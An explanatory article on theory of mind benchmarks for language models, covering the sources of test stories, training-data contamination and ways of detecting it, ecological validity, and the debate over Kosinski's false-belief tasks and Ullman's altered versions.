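# Synthetic and human-authored data in theory of mind benchmarks for language models: contamination and ecological validity

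## What theory of mind benchmarks contain and why the source of the material matters

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge, to oneself and others. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper about chimpanzees. Developmental psychologists then built tests of it for children, and computer scientists have since adapted those tests for language models. These models are programs that learn from large bodies of text to continue or answer a piece of writing. A theory of mind benchmark is a collection of such tests with a fixed scoring method.

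The stories in theory of mind benchmarks can come from psychology journals, computer programs, other language models, hired writers or recordings of people talking, and the source affects what a score means. If a story was in a model's training data, the model may repeat a memorized answer. Machine-generated stories may leave out most of what makes real social situations hard to interpret.

### Two classic stories

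The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, acted it out for children with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. As controls, the experimenter then asks where the marble really is (the box) and where it was in the beginning (the basket).

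Every child in the study got both control questions right, which rules out the possibility that those who failed the belief question had lost track of the marble. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, against 4 of 20 autistic children. Typically developing children start to pass at about age four. Most three-year-olds point to the box, according to Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010).

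The story gives Sally a false belief because a child could otherwise predict where she will search without thinking about her mind. If the marble had stayed in the basket, the child would only need to know where the marble is. Tracking Sally's belief and tracking the marble give different answers only when her belief differs from the facts. Psychologists call any test with this structure a false-belief task. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces the reasoning behind this design to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

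Bloom and German thought the task was a poor all-purpose measure. A child can fail it for many reasons, because passing requires following two characters, noticing what Sally could not have seen, remembering both locations, and understanding that the question is about where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. They considered success informative, and thought it would be big news if a chimpanzee or a two-year-old passed. Success is informative in those cases because chimpanzees and two-year-olds have not been exposed to the literature on false-belief tasks, whereas a language model has quite possibly been trained on it.

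The other classic is the unexpected-contents task, which Perner, Leekam and Wimmer introduced in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987). In the original, a child sees a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and learns that it holds pencils. The tester can then ask what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used a version for language models that later papers have repeatedly critiqued. A bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label without opening it. The model has to complete two sentences, one about what Sam sees in the bag when she opens it (popcorn) and one about what she tells a friend on the phone that the bag she has just found is full of (chocolate).

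A model could get this right with a simple rule, such as "the character is always wrong" or "repeat whatever is on the label". Kosinski therefore added three control stories in which Sam's belief is true.

| Version of the story | What changes | What is in the bag | What Sam believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Nothing | Popcorn | Chocolate |
| Open container | Sam looks inside before reading the label | Popcorn | Popcorn |
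| Correct label | The label reads "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Informed protagonist | A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and Sam believes it | Popcorn | Popcorn |

Each of the four stories also has a reversed version, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model gets credit for the task only if it answers all sixteen questions about the eight stories correctly. A model that always answers that the character is wrong fails the three controls, and one that always repeats the label passes the correct-label control but fails the other two.

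### The parts of a test item

Most benchmarks for language models follow the format of the children's tests. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual format as a short written scenario followed by questions about the characters, often multiple-choice, with accuracy as the score. A multiple-choice item consists of the scenario, the question, the answer options and an answer key, which records the option that counts as correct. With one correct option and three wrong ones, called distractors, blind guessing scores 25%. Kosinski's items instead give the model a sentence to finish, and the first telling word ("popcorn" or "chocolate") determines the score.

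The questions focus heavily on belief. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 220 theory of mind measures for young children, 75.5% of which dealt only with beliefs, and they find the same narrow focus in the benchmarks that draw on those measures.

Questions also differ in order, which is the number of mental states nested in one another. Suppose Sally looks back through the window after leaving and sees Anne move the marble. "Where does Sally think the marble is?" is a first-order question, and the answer is now the box. "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks it is?" is second-order, and the answer is the basket if Anne did not notice Sally watching. If Anne did notice, but Sally doesn't realise this, the second-order answer changes to the box because Anne knows that Sally knows. The answer to the third-order question, "Where does Sally think that Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is?",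 is then the basket, because Sally still believes that Anne did not see her. Researchers have used questions up to the sixth order.

The same item can also test different things depending on what the model has seen beforehand. In zero-shot testing, the model gets the item without worked examples or practice on that benchmark. In few-shot testing, the prompt includes a few solved items first. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes the model itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of about 27 percentage points from fine-tuning on stories from ExploreToM, a system that generates difficult theory of mind stories, and takes this as evidence that models can learn the task from the right data. That may be right, but the gain alone does not show whether a model has learned to track beliefs or has learned how such stories tend to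 go.

### Four sources of material

Template-generated material comes from a program that fills slots in fixed sentence patterns with details such as a name, an object, two containers and a room. ToMi, a widely used benchmark based on the Sally-Anne task, works this way. Model-generated material is text that a language model wrote, with or without people checking it. One example is the conversations in FANToM, in which characters come and go and miss parts of the discussion. Human-written material is text that people write for testing, as Kosinski's research assistant did. Naturally occurring material was produced for purposes other than testing, like the recorded spoken conversations from which Common-ToM takes its items.

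The source categories can overlap. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen benchmarks by the source of their contexts and lists BigToM as template-based. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes BigToM as a scheme for prompting a language model to write the stories. Both descriptions are fair, since a template can fix the causal structure of a story while a model supplies the words.

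A single item can also mix sources. DialToM uses conversations between people, drawn from counselling, emotional support and attempts at persuasion. The language model GPT-4o wrote the answer options, and 22 paid verifiers then checked that one option was clearly right and the others plausible but wrong. Only the scenarios in such a benchmark can be called "natural". Any telltale patterns in the machine's writing would appear in the options that the model being tested has to choose from.

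*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds and found that only a third relied on a single source of material. About 43% included new handcrafted items, about as many reused items from older benchmarks, and 31% included items generated by a language model.

### Contamination and construct validity

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Kosinski assumed that models had already met the classic false-belief stories, and had new ones written in August 2021 for models whose training data ended before September of that year. This addresses the wording but does less about the plot. The story about the popcorn bag still has recognisably the same plot as the Smarties tube test, and Bean and colleagues count memorising closely related information as a threat, along with leaks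 of the items themselves. Hu and colleagues add a later route, which they call training away, in which a developer updates a model on its published failures and the model then passes those items without any change in how it reasons.

Contamination damages construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot on its own head rather than the one in the mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognised itself or that the test was worthless for children.

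How much memorisation matters depends on what is being claimed about the model. Hu and colleagues point out that people who credit a model with theory of mind may mean either that its answers match human answers or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Memorised answers can match human answers on the memorised items, but they give little reason to expect a match on new items and are no evidence of the same kind of computation.

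A test can lack construct validity even if it is uncontaminated. The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, long a standard measure of theory of mind in adults, shows photographs of eyes and asks what the person feels. Wang and colleagues cite research concluding that it measures emotion recognition rather than theory of mind.

### Ecological validity

Ecological validity is, roughly, the degree to which a test's materials, tasks and results correspond to the real situations they are meant to inform us about. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term in the mid-twentieth century with a more exact meaning, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world it indicates, such as the size of an image on the retina and the size of the object itself. He used a separate term, representative design, for the principle that experimenters should sample situations as carefully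 as they sample people. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, describe how later writers conflated the two and then applied "ecological validity" to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, mostly without defining it.

Holleman and colleagues recount a late nineteenth-century dispute over Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in puzzle boxes. Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situation unnatural without saying what was wrong with it. The same reply applies to anyone who dismisses a benchmark as "artificial" without explaining why that is a problem. Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to stop referring to the "real world" and name the specific context they care about.

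Ecological validity has two senses that are both useful for theory of mind benchmarks and should be kept distinct. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* (Horan, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes them for tests of people with schizophrenia. Resemblance (verisimilitude) is how closely the demands of a test match those of everyday life, which is a matter of judgement. Prediction (veridicality) is how well scores track people's actual functioning, which researchers can measure as a correlation. Better resemblance does not guarantee better prediction. Conventional tests built from abstract shapes and symbols resemble daily life very little, yet they still correlate modestly with everyday functioning in schizophrenia, at about 0.2 to 0.3.

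To be ecologically valid, a benchmark needs a realistic task as well as realistic material. In one part of DialToM, the model receives a written profile of a speaker's mental state, including beliefs, desires and emotions, and has to pick how the dialogue continues without seeing the conversation so far. The source conversations are between real people, but a counsellor never has to work from a written list of a client's thoughts without the client's words. Yadav and colleagues removed the conversation to stop models from matching its topics to those in the options, which made the measurement cleaner but the task less realistic.

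### The trade-off between novelty and realism

Test material that is new to a model tends to be less realistic. A program or a language model can generate unpublished stories, and replace them when they leak, but the stories are invented to fit a test. Recorded conversations have the hesitations, omissions and shared history of real talk, but they may already be in the training data. The three collections behind DialToM date from 2019, 2021 and 2022, so a model tested in 2026 may well have been trained on the conversations, though not on the new questions about them.

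A template can produce a story in which every noun is new but the plot appears thousands of times in the model's training data. Text from a language model may echo data that the tested model also learned from, which is one reason Bean and colleagues recommend contamination checks when a model has generated the items. Human-written stories avoid some of these problems, but they are slow to make and stop being new once they enter training data. Kosinski put the forty tasks online for other researchers to use, so they could end up in the next model's training data.

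## How test material gets into training data and how the overlap is detected

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers adjust the model with smaller collections of instructions, conversations and rated answers. Test material can enter in either phase, as an exact copy or in another form. For example, a false-belief story can reach a model as a file from a benchmark's download page, a textbook's retelling of the Sally-Anne task, a similar story from a story generator, or a correction made after a published failure. Most detection methods look for exact copies and detect other forms only by chance.

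### Copies and retellings

Test material enters training data most directly as a verbatim copy. Researchers put a benchmark online for others to use, and a program collecting web pages for training picks it up. A developer can fairly easily exclude the official download page, but copies elsewhere on the web are a bigger problem. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) calls them nearly impossible to control. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosted copies of two language datasets even though their licences forbid it.

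A copied test item distorts scores more if the answer comes with it. Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, distinguishes training data that contains only a test's questions from training data that also contains the right answers. The questions alone can still give a model an advantage. The effect on scores varies widely. Li cites a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta that scored 78.8 on the contaminated part of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, and 63.5 on the clean part. The earlier GPT-3 did only 1–2% worse on the clean items of two other benchmarks. These comparisons are not controlled, and the contaminated items may also be easier.

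Famous tests also spread through retellings. The Sally-Anne task appears in textbooks, lecture notes, encyclopaedias and many papers, usually with the right answer and an explanation. A model trained on these has been exposed to the plot and the solution even if its training data contains no benchmark items. Articles that criticise the benchmarks can also become training data for later models. The article by Hu and colleagues, for example, prints Kosinski's popcorn story, followed by a version with a transparent bag, and explains where models go wrong on that version.

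### Lookalike data

A model can also train on stories that have a test's structure but none of its wording. Li and Flanigan (2023) use the term "task contamination" for training data that contains worked examples of a task. A model trained on such examples is no longer taking the test zero-shot, even if every test item is new to it.

Li and Flanigan searched the post-training data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models built from LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on that task. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of judging whether a film review is positive, and Alpaca scored 14.6% higher than LLaMA on that task. Li and Flanigan conclude that a small number of examples can compromise a zero-shot test. That is plausible, but their figures are noisy, since Alpaca's largest gain,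 24.2%, came on a task for which the search found no examples.

False-belief stories are especially prone to this problem because so many of them follow the same plot. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote the test stories for *ToMBench* from scratch. A version of GPT-4 trailed their human participants by about ten points overall but outscored them on the false-belief questions. The researchers attribute the false-belief result to the many existing samples of the task and to its rigid template. Verbatim copies in the training data cannot explain that result, because the stories were new.

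Other researchers have deliberately trained models on theory of mind data to find out what carries over to new tests. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of training on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct answers that the trainers supply. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, such as one for a correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning often matched or beat reinforcement learning, and its gains carried over to several benchmarks, even though it never explicitly trained the models to write structured reasoning. If the benchmarks demanded step-by-step reasoning about minds, one would expect the models trained with reinforcement learning to do better,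 because they had learned to write such reasoning out.

Lu and colleagues infer that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental states, by using rules that happen to fit how the test data is built. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that a high score is poor evidence that a model tracked beliefs. Good answers without written reasoning do not prove that it tracked none, because a model can work something out internally without writing down the steps.

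*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) also examined reinforcement learning in small models and reached the conclusion in its title. This seems to conflict with the transfer that Lu and colleagues saw. Both results could hold if transfer depends on how closely the new test resembles the training stories. A rule such as "a character believes whatever was true when she left the room" would work on any benchmark built from departures and returns, but not on questions about hidden emotions or tactful lies. Larger models may learn something more general from the same data.

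Transfer can also occur between benchmarks that look different. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) translated samples of three English benchmarks into Chinese, German, French and Japanese: the template-generated stories of ToMi, the model-generated conversations of FANToM, and NegotiationToM, which asks about the beliefs, desires and intentions of people negotiating over camping supplies. They then fine-tuned three small models on the ToMi and NegotiationToM samples and tested them on FANToM. Accuracy rose by around 10–50%, and Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on both sets reached 51.6% on the Chinese belief questions.

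Chan and colleagues take this result as a sign that varied training data improves belief reasoning in general. The result also makes contamination harder to detect, because a model trained on leaked ToMi stories could improve on FANToM without having seen any of it. The same doubt applies to the gain from fine-tuning on ExploreToM stories. Whether such practice counts as cheating depends on what is being claimed about the model. Children also get better at tasks with practice, but a model's score after practice no longer shows what it could do without it.

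### Training away

Hu and colleagues explain "training away" by analogy with a multiplication program that only looks up answers in a table. Whenever the program fails on a new pair of numbers, it adds the pair and the correct product to the table, so its score keeps rising. If people only ask about a limited range of numbers, the program will eventually answer every question correctly without multiplying anything.

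When a developer updates a model on an altered story it failed, it is like adding an entry to the table. The update might change the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or only add examples to the text it receives with each question. Hu and colleagues count both as training away the failure, because neither changes how the model reasons about beliefs.

Outsiders cannot rule this out for a closed model, which they can reach only through the developer's website or programming interface. They do not know what data it was originally trained on, and the developer can update it at any time. Test questions also pass through the developer's servers, so a test can leak before it is published. Li and Flanigan describe a possible case involving FOMC, a dataset of financial texts. Its creators released it after the training data cut-off for OpenAI's GPT-3 series, yet the later models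 in that series did remarkably well on it. The creators had tried their material on GPT-3 models before the release, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those queries to update the models. They have no proof, and Hu and colleagues likewise describe training away only as a possibility.

Writing new items is the usual answer to contamination, but it works only briefly here. A new set of stories is informative until researchers publish the failures, after which the developer can add it to the table too. Critics also tend to reuse a few alterations, such as a transparent container or a friend who reveals what is inside, so an update on last year's altered stories may also cover this year's. Hu and colleagues point out that ordinary contamination can make successive models appear to improve, whereas training away published failures can make a single model appear to improve under an unchanged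 name.

Some researchers recommend testing open models because they can download and keep the files. If a saved copy passes a test written later, nobody can have trained it on the answers in between. This protects against later updates, but not against anything the model had already learned before its release. It also leaves out the closed models that most people use.

### Searching the training data

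A tester who has the training data can search it for the test items. Most such searches use n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The tester splits a test item into all its n-grams, looks for each one in the training data, and either reports the share found or flags the item if that share passes a threshold.

Suppose the training data contains the sentence "Sally puts the marble in her basket and leaves the room", and a test item reads "Sally puts the marble in her basket and goes outside". The test sentence has ten words and therefore six 5-grams:

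| 5-gram in the test item | In the training data? |
|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in | Yes |
| puts the marble in her | Yes |
| the marble in her basket | Yes |
| marble in her basket and | Yes |
| in her basket and goes | No |
| her basket and goes outside | No |

The overlap is four out of six, or 67%. Developers have chosen different thresholds for what counts as contamination. According to Li, the GPT-3 team flagged any item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, while Google's PaLM team flagged an item if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared there. The marble sentence would count as clean under both rules, because its longest shared run is eight words and only one of its three 8-grams appears in the training sentence.

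The method misses copies with small changes in wording. "Mark puts the coin in his drawer and goes outside" tells the same story as the training sentence but shares no 5-gram with it, and neither would a French translation. Li and Flanigan note that the method can miss even a true copy if the two versions are stored in different file formats. Template-generated tests can also cause false alarms. Stories from one template share many phrases, so one leaked story can make unpublished stories from the same template look contaminated.

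The greater obstacle is that few developers let outsiders search their training data. The GPT-3 team had the data, so it could report that over 90% of the items in three reading benchmarks were contaminated. Outside researchers can't run the same check on a closed model, so they have to look for traces of the test items in its output.

### Asking the model for the test

Li and Flanigan's probe is a single request asking the model for an example of a named task. If the model produces one, they count this as evidence that its training data contained such examples. The example does not have to match a real item, because they want to know whether the model was trained on the task at all. The probe can therefore detect exposure to reworded or similar versions of test items, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular benchmark has leaked.

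The probe works only on models that can follow instructions, and it misses a good deal of overlap even in those. It extracted no film-review examples from Alpaca, although the direct search had found eight in Alpaca's data. But it extracted news-classification examples from Vicuna that the search had missed.

Chen and colleagues used this probe on the most famous theory of mind test, with the prompt "Give a Sally-Anne Test example and its answer." GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the story with Sally, Anne, the marble, the basket and the box, the question of where Sally would look, and the right answer. Their wording was close to the original study's.

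The result is not surprising, and Chen and colleagues offer it only as a simple illustration. A psychology student could do the same from a lecture, without having memorised any benchmark. But it shows that both models could have answered the original Sally-Anne question from memory, so that question cannot be used to tell whether they can reason about beliefs.

### Asking for an exact continuation

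Golchin and Surdeanu designed a stricter probe. The tester gives the model the name of a dataset, a split (training, validation or test) and the first part of an item from that split, along with the item's label if it has one. The model has to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. As a control, the tester asks the model to complete the same text without naming the dataset.

One of their examples comes from WNLI, a dataset about what pronouns refer to. A dog chases a cat up a tree, and the text continues, "It waited at the top." When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 completed the item word for word with "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence with the same meaning. A model could guess such a short sentence from the story alone, so the prompt without the name serves as a control. GPT-4 could understand the story equally well under both prompts,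 which differed only in whether they named the dataset.

Golchin and Surdeanu judge a whole portion of a dataset from ten randomly drawn items. In the simpler of their two procedures, software scores how similar each completion is to the original, and the portion counts as contaminated if naming the dataset makes the completions significantly more similar. The more accurate procedure uses GPT-4 to compare the completions with the originals, and flags the portion if GPT-4 finds at least one exact match or two near-exact matches.

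This second procedure agreed with two human experts on all 14 dataset portions for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. The experts also looked for matches in the model's completions and applied the same counting rule, so their agreement shows that GPT-4, as the judge, can recognise a match, but not how often leaked data produces one. A second experiment comes closer to measuring that. Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets for which it had shown no earlier sign of contamination, and the probe then detected all three. Still, recent and concentrated training is probably easier to detect than one copy among billions of web pages.

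There are several ways for the probe to miss a leak:

- **Small samples.** If a model could reproduce a quarter of a benchmark's items, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).
- **Filters.** Developers try to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. Golchin and Surdeanu also tried an older method that asks for the first items of a dataset, and it gave no clear verdict on any of the 14 portions for GPT-4, probably because of such filters.
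- **The wrong name.** The conversations in DialToM appeared in other collections years before DialToM existed. A model may know them well and still not connect them with that name.

### Comparing perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text *d* with *N* tokens, Li computes

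log-perplexity(*d*) = −(1/*N*) × Σ log₂ *q*(*dᵢ* | *d*₁, …, *dᵢ*₋₁)

where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. Perplexity itself is 2 raised to this power. If a model gives every token in a story a probability of 1/2, the log-perplexity is 1 and the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 1/8, the log-perplexity is 3 and the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing each time among eight equally likely tokens. Text that a model has memorised tends to have low perplexity.

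Simple text can have low perplexity even if the model has never seen it, so perplexity alone can't show whether a benchmark was in the training data. Li therefore compares the benchmark's perplexity with that of two other sets of text from the same kind of source and of similar length and format, one that the model very probably trained on and one written after the model's release. For benchmarks built on Wikipedia passages, Li used old versions of Wikipedia for the first set and articles from June and July 2023 for the second. If the benchmark's perplexity is closer to that of the old text, the model has probably memorised some of the benchmark.

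Li tested GPT-3 and three LLaMA models this way and found signs of memorisation in three reading benchmarks and one news-summary benchmark, generally stronger in the larger models. Li found no clear sign of it in a set of multiple-choice exam questions. However, the comparison sets are only rough baselines. The largest LLaMA model had even lower perplexity on the news-summary benchmark than on the news articles meant to represent memorised text. For the reading benchmarks, Li could compare only the passages, not the questions and answers, so the results do not show whether the models had seen the answers.

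This method would be hard to apply to theory of mind stories. The sentences in ToMi are so regular that even a new story from the same template would have low perplexity. A tester would have to compare ToMi's stories with new ones from that template, which could detect memorization of particular stories but not familiarity with the template. Model-generated stories consist of words to which some language model assigned high probability, so a related model may predict them easily even if it never trained on them. The method also requires the probability of each token, which developers of closed models do not always provide.

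### Results for ToMi, FANToM and NegotiationToM

Chan and colleagues ran both kinds of prompt on the three benchmarks in XToM. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, for an example of each test by name, 100 times per language. They also gave the models the opening of 100 different stories from each benchmark and asked for the exact continuation. People then checked the responses against the real items. ToMi produced these matches out of 100:

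| Language | Example by name: DeepSeek R1 | Example by name: GPT-4o | Continuation: DeepSeek R1 | Continuation: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 36 | 10 | 12 |
| Chinese | 33 | 34 | 4 | 10 |
| German | 23 | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| French | 25 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Japanese | 18 | 13 | 0 | 8 |

For FANToM and NegotiationToM, every count was zero.

The ToMi figures are good evidence that both models have learned the pattern of ToMi stories. They are weaker evidence that the models memorised particular stories, because Chan and colleagues count matches to ToMi "story patterns or even data instances" together. A model that learned the Sally-Anne plot elsewhere could produce a ToMi pattern without having been trained on the ToMi file. The continuation prompts test memorisation more specifically, but ToMi's sentences are predictable enough that some matches could be guesses. Golchin and Surdeanu's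 control prompt would have helped to estimate how many, but the prompts Chan and colleagues list do not include one.

The models are unlikely to have produced the matches in Chinese by memorising Chinese wording, because ToMi is an English benchmark and Chan and colleagues made the Chinese version themselves. The models must have carried over either the content of English items or the general pattern. A leak in one language can therefore help a model in another, where a search for matching words would find nothing.

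Chan and colleagues suggest, based on the zeros for FANToM and NegotiationToM, that contamination may not be a primary concern in XToM, but this goes further than the evidence allows. The three benchmarks also differ in age and length. ToMi came out in 2019, four years before FANToM, so it had more time to spread. Its stories average about 51 English words, against 139 for NegotiationToM and 636 for FANToM, and a short, formulaic story is much easier to reproduce than a long conversation. A model could have trained on every FANToM conversation and benefited from it without being able to reproduce any of them.

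In the table, DeepSeek R1 produced 23 matches in German when the prompt asked for a ToMi example by name and none when it asked for a continuation. Anyone who ran only the continuation probe in German would have concluded that DeepSeek R1 had not memorized ToMi.

Li and Flanigan describe this asymmetry in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that are flagged. They say that searches of the training data, requests for examples and checks for exact reproduction have high precision but low recall, so a match is strong evidence of exposure but the lack of a match is only weak evidence against it. These methods miss paraphrases and translations because the words differ. They often miss post-training data because developers seldom publish it, and because training on a few hundred corrected answers can change how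 a model responds without teaching it to recite the questions.

### Using dates as evidence

Dates can reveal contamination that leaves no matching words. Li and Flanigan paired 12 models with 16 classification datasets and sorted the 192 pairs by whether the dataset was released before or after the model's training cut-off. For each pair, they checked whether the model beat a trivial strategy of always giving the most common answer. Models did so significantly more often on datasets released before the cut-off. In 51 pairs, the dataset was newer than the training data and the model could not produce an example of the task. The model beat the trivial strategy by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairs.

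Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap between older and newer datasets. Li and Flanigan excluded tasks that language models were known to find difficult, then checked how well models did on the rest after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was unrelated to release date (R² = 0.001). The models in this study date from 2020 to 2023 and were far weaker than current ones, so the result is better evidence for the usefulness of comparing dates than for what models can do on new tasks today.

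Li and Flanigan describe this method as having high recall and low precision, the reverse of the text-based checks. It can detect the effect of paraphrased or translated material, but it cannot identify what leaked, and other changes over time can produce the same pattern.

### Keeping tests out of training data

The simplest precaution is for a research group to keep its test stories private and run models on them itself, as with MoToMQA, a handwritten test of higher-order questions. A less drastic option is to publish the questions and withhold the answers, as WNLI's organisers did for its test portion. They published the validation portion with its labels, and Golchin and Surdeanu found that GPT-4 could reproduce items from it.

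Secrecy is a serious problem for theory of mind tests in particular because other researchers cannot check whether the stories are ambiguous, the answer key is right, or the wording gives the answer away. It also doesn't fully protect tests of closed models, because the developer receives the questions the first time anyone runs them. The FOMC case shows how that might matter.

Benchmark makers can also include a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, the model almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. Canary strings are easy to add, but they rely on developers to run the filter and on everyone who copies the benchmark to keep the string. Translations, blog posts and papers that quote a few of the stories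 usually leave it out.

In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, whose recommendations Li and Flanigan cite, Jacovi and colleagues recommend encrypting test data before posting it online. A program that collects web pages cannot read an encrypted file, but a researcher with the key can. The protection ends when someone posts a decrypted copy.

Test makers who use dated releases assume that their tests will leak, so they replace them on a schedule. Each batch of stories is labeled with its creation date, and testers use only batches newer than the model's training data. Every batch adds expense, and each new one has to be as difficult as the last, or a change in scores will be impossible to interpret. Testers also need to know when the model's training data ends. That date is hard to establish for a closed model, which may have been updated since.

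## How much familiar tests overstate a model's ability

A leaked benchmark can raise a model's score a great deal or hardly at all. A simple formula shows what the effect depends on:

observed accuracy = c·m + (1 − c)·a

If a model recognises a share *c* of a benchmark's items, and its accuracy is *m* on those items and *a* on unfamiliar ones, its score is *cm* + (1 − *c*)*a*. Suppose it recognises 40% of the items, gets all of those right, and gets 75% of the rest right. Its score is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85, which is ten percentage points higher than if all the items had been unfamiliar.

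The inflation is *c*·(*m* − *a*), so a leak raises the score most for a model that would otherwise do badly. If the model got 95% of unfamiliar items right, the same leak would add only two points. Recognition can also lower a score. If someone alters a famous story so that the right answer changes, a model that recognises the story may give the old answer, and *m* falls towards zero.

The trouble with the formula is that outsiders rarely know *c*, because detection methods miss so many leaks. A score of 85% is therefore compatible with very different levels of ability, even if we assume that the model gets every recognised item right:

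| Share of items recognised (c) | Accuracy on unfamiliar items (a) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 85% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 60% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50% |

On a test with two answer options, the last row describes a model that guesses whenever it doesn't recognise the story.

Researchers usually get around this by writing new items and comparing the scores, but the new items may be harder or easier than the old ones. If the model's accuracy on the new items is *a′*, the gap between old and new is c·(m − a) + (a − a′), where the second term reflects only the difference in difficulty. In the example above, if the score dropped from 85% to 65%, ten points of the drop would come from familiarity and ten from difficulty. Testing people on both sets gives a rough estimate of the second term, though items that are harder for people may not be harder for a model.

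Rewording a story also leaves its plot unchanged, so a model that has learned the plot may score just as well. To detect this, researchers have to change the story's structure so that the usual answer becomes wrong.

### The dispute over Kosinski's tasks

The first version of Kosinski's study appeared in February 2023 and used only false-belief stories. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3.5, performed at the level of nine-year-old children. Kosinski argued that either language models had acquired theory of mind or the standard tests did not measure it.

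Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected both options. He took one of Kosinski's unexpected-contents stories and one about a moved object, made four alterations to each, and recorded the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to each answer. In the story about the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", the model should no longer have predicted that Sam expects chocolate. It did so anyway:

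- with 95% probability when the bag was transparent
- with 98% when Sam could not read
- with 97% when a friend whom Sam believed had told her to ignore the label
- with 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

Some of these failures depended on the exact prompt. The 95% figure for the transparent bag came from a prompt ending "She believes that the bag is full of". When the prompt ended with "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 gave popcorn the higher probability, 58% to 36%. Ullman originally reported a failure on that prompt too, but later traced it to an accidental double space.

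In a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski objected that Ullman had chosen only two of the forty tasks. Ullman's paper contains an answer. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should not average the results and credit it with 99% success at multiplication. The one failure suggests that it never learned a general method. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but it isn't evidence of how common they are.

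In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much familiar tests overstate a model's ability. One of them wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's forty stories, following Ullman's alterations, and another checked them. The full set also included true-belief stories and had 183 examples. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on this set with Ullman's result for a single story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

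| Alteration | GPT-3.5: probability of the wrong answer in Ullman's story | GPT-4: accuracy in the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% or less | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 97% | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 99% | 68.8% |
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 0% |
| The object is *on* the containers instead of *in* them | 97% | 0% |

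GPT-4's zeros came from consistently giving the answer that would have been correct in the standard story. A model that was merely confused by the alterations would sometimes have been right by chance. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with "on", so performance on these altered items fell as performance on the originals improved.

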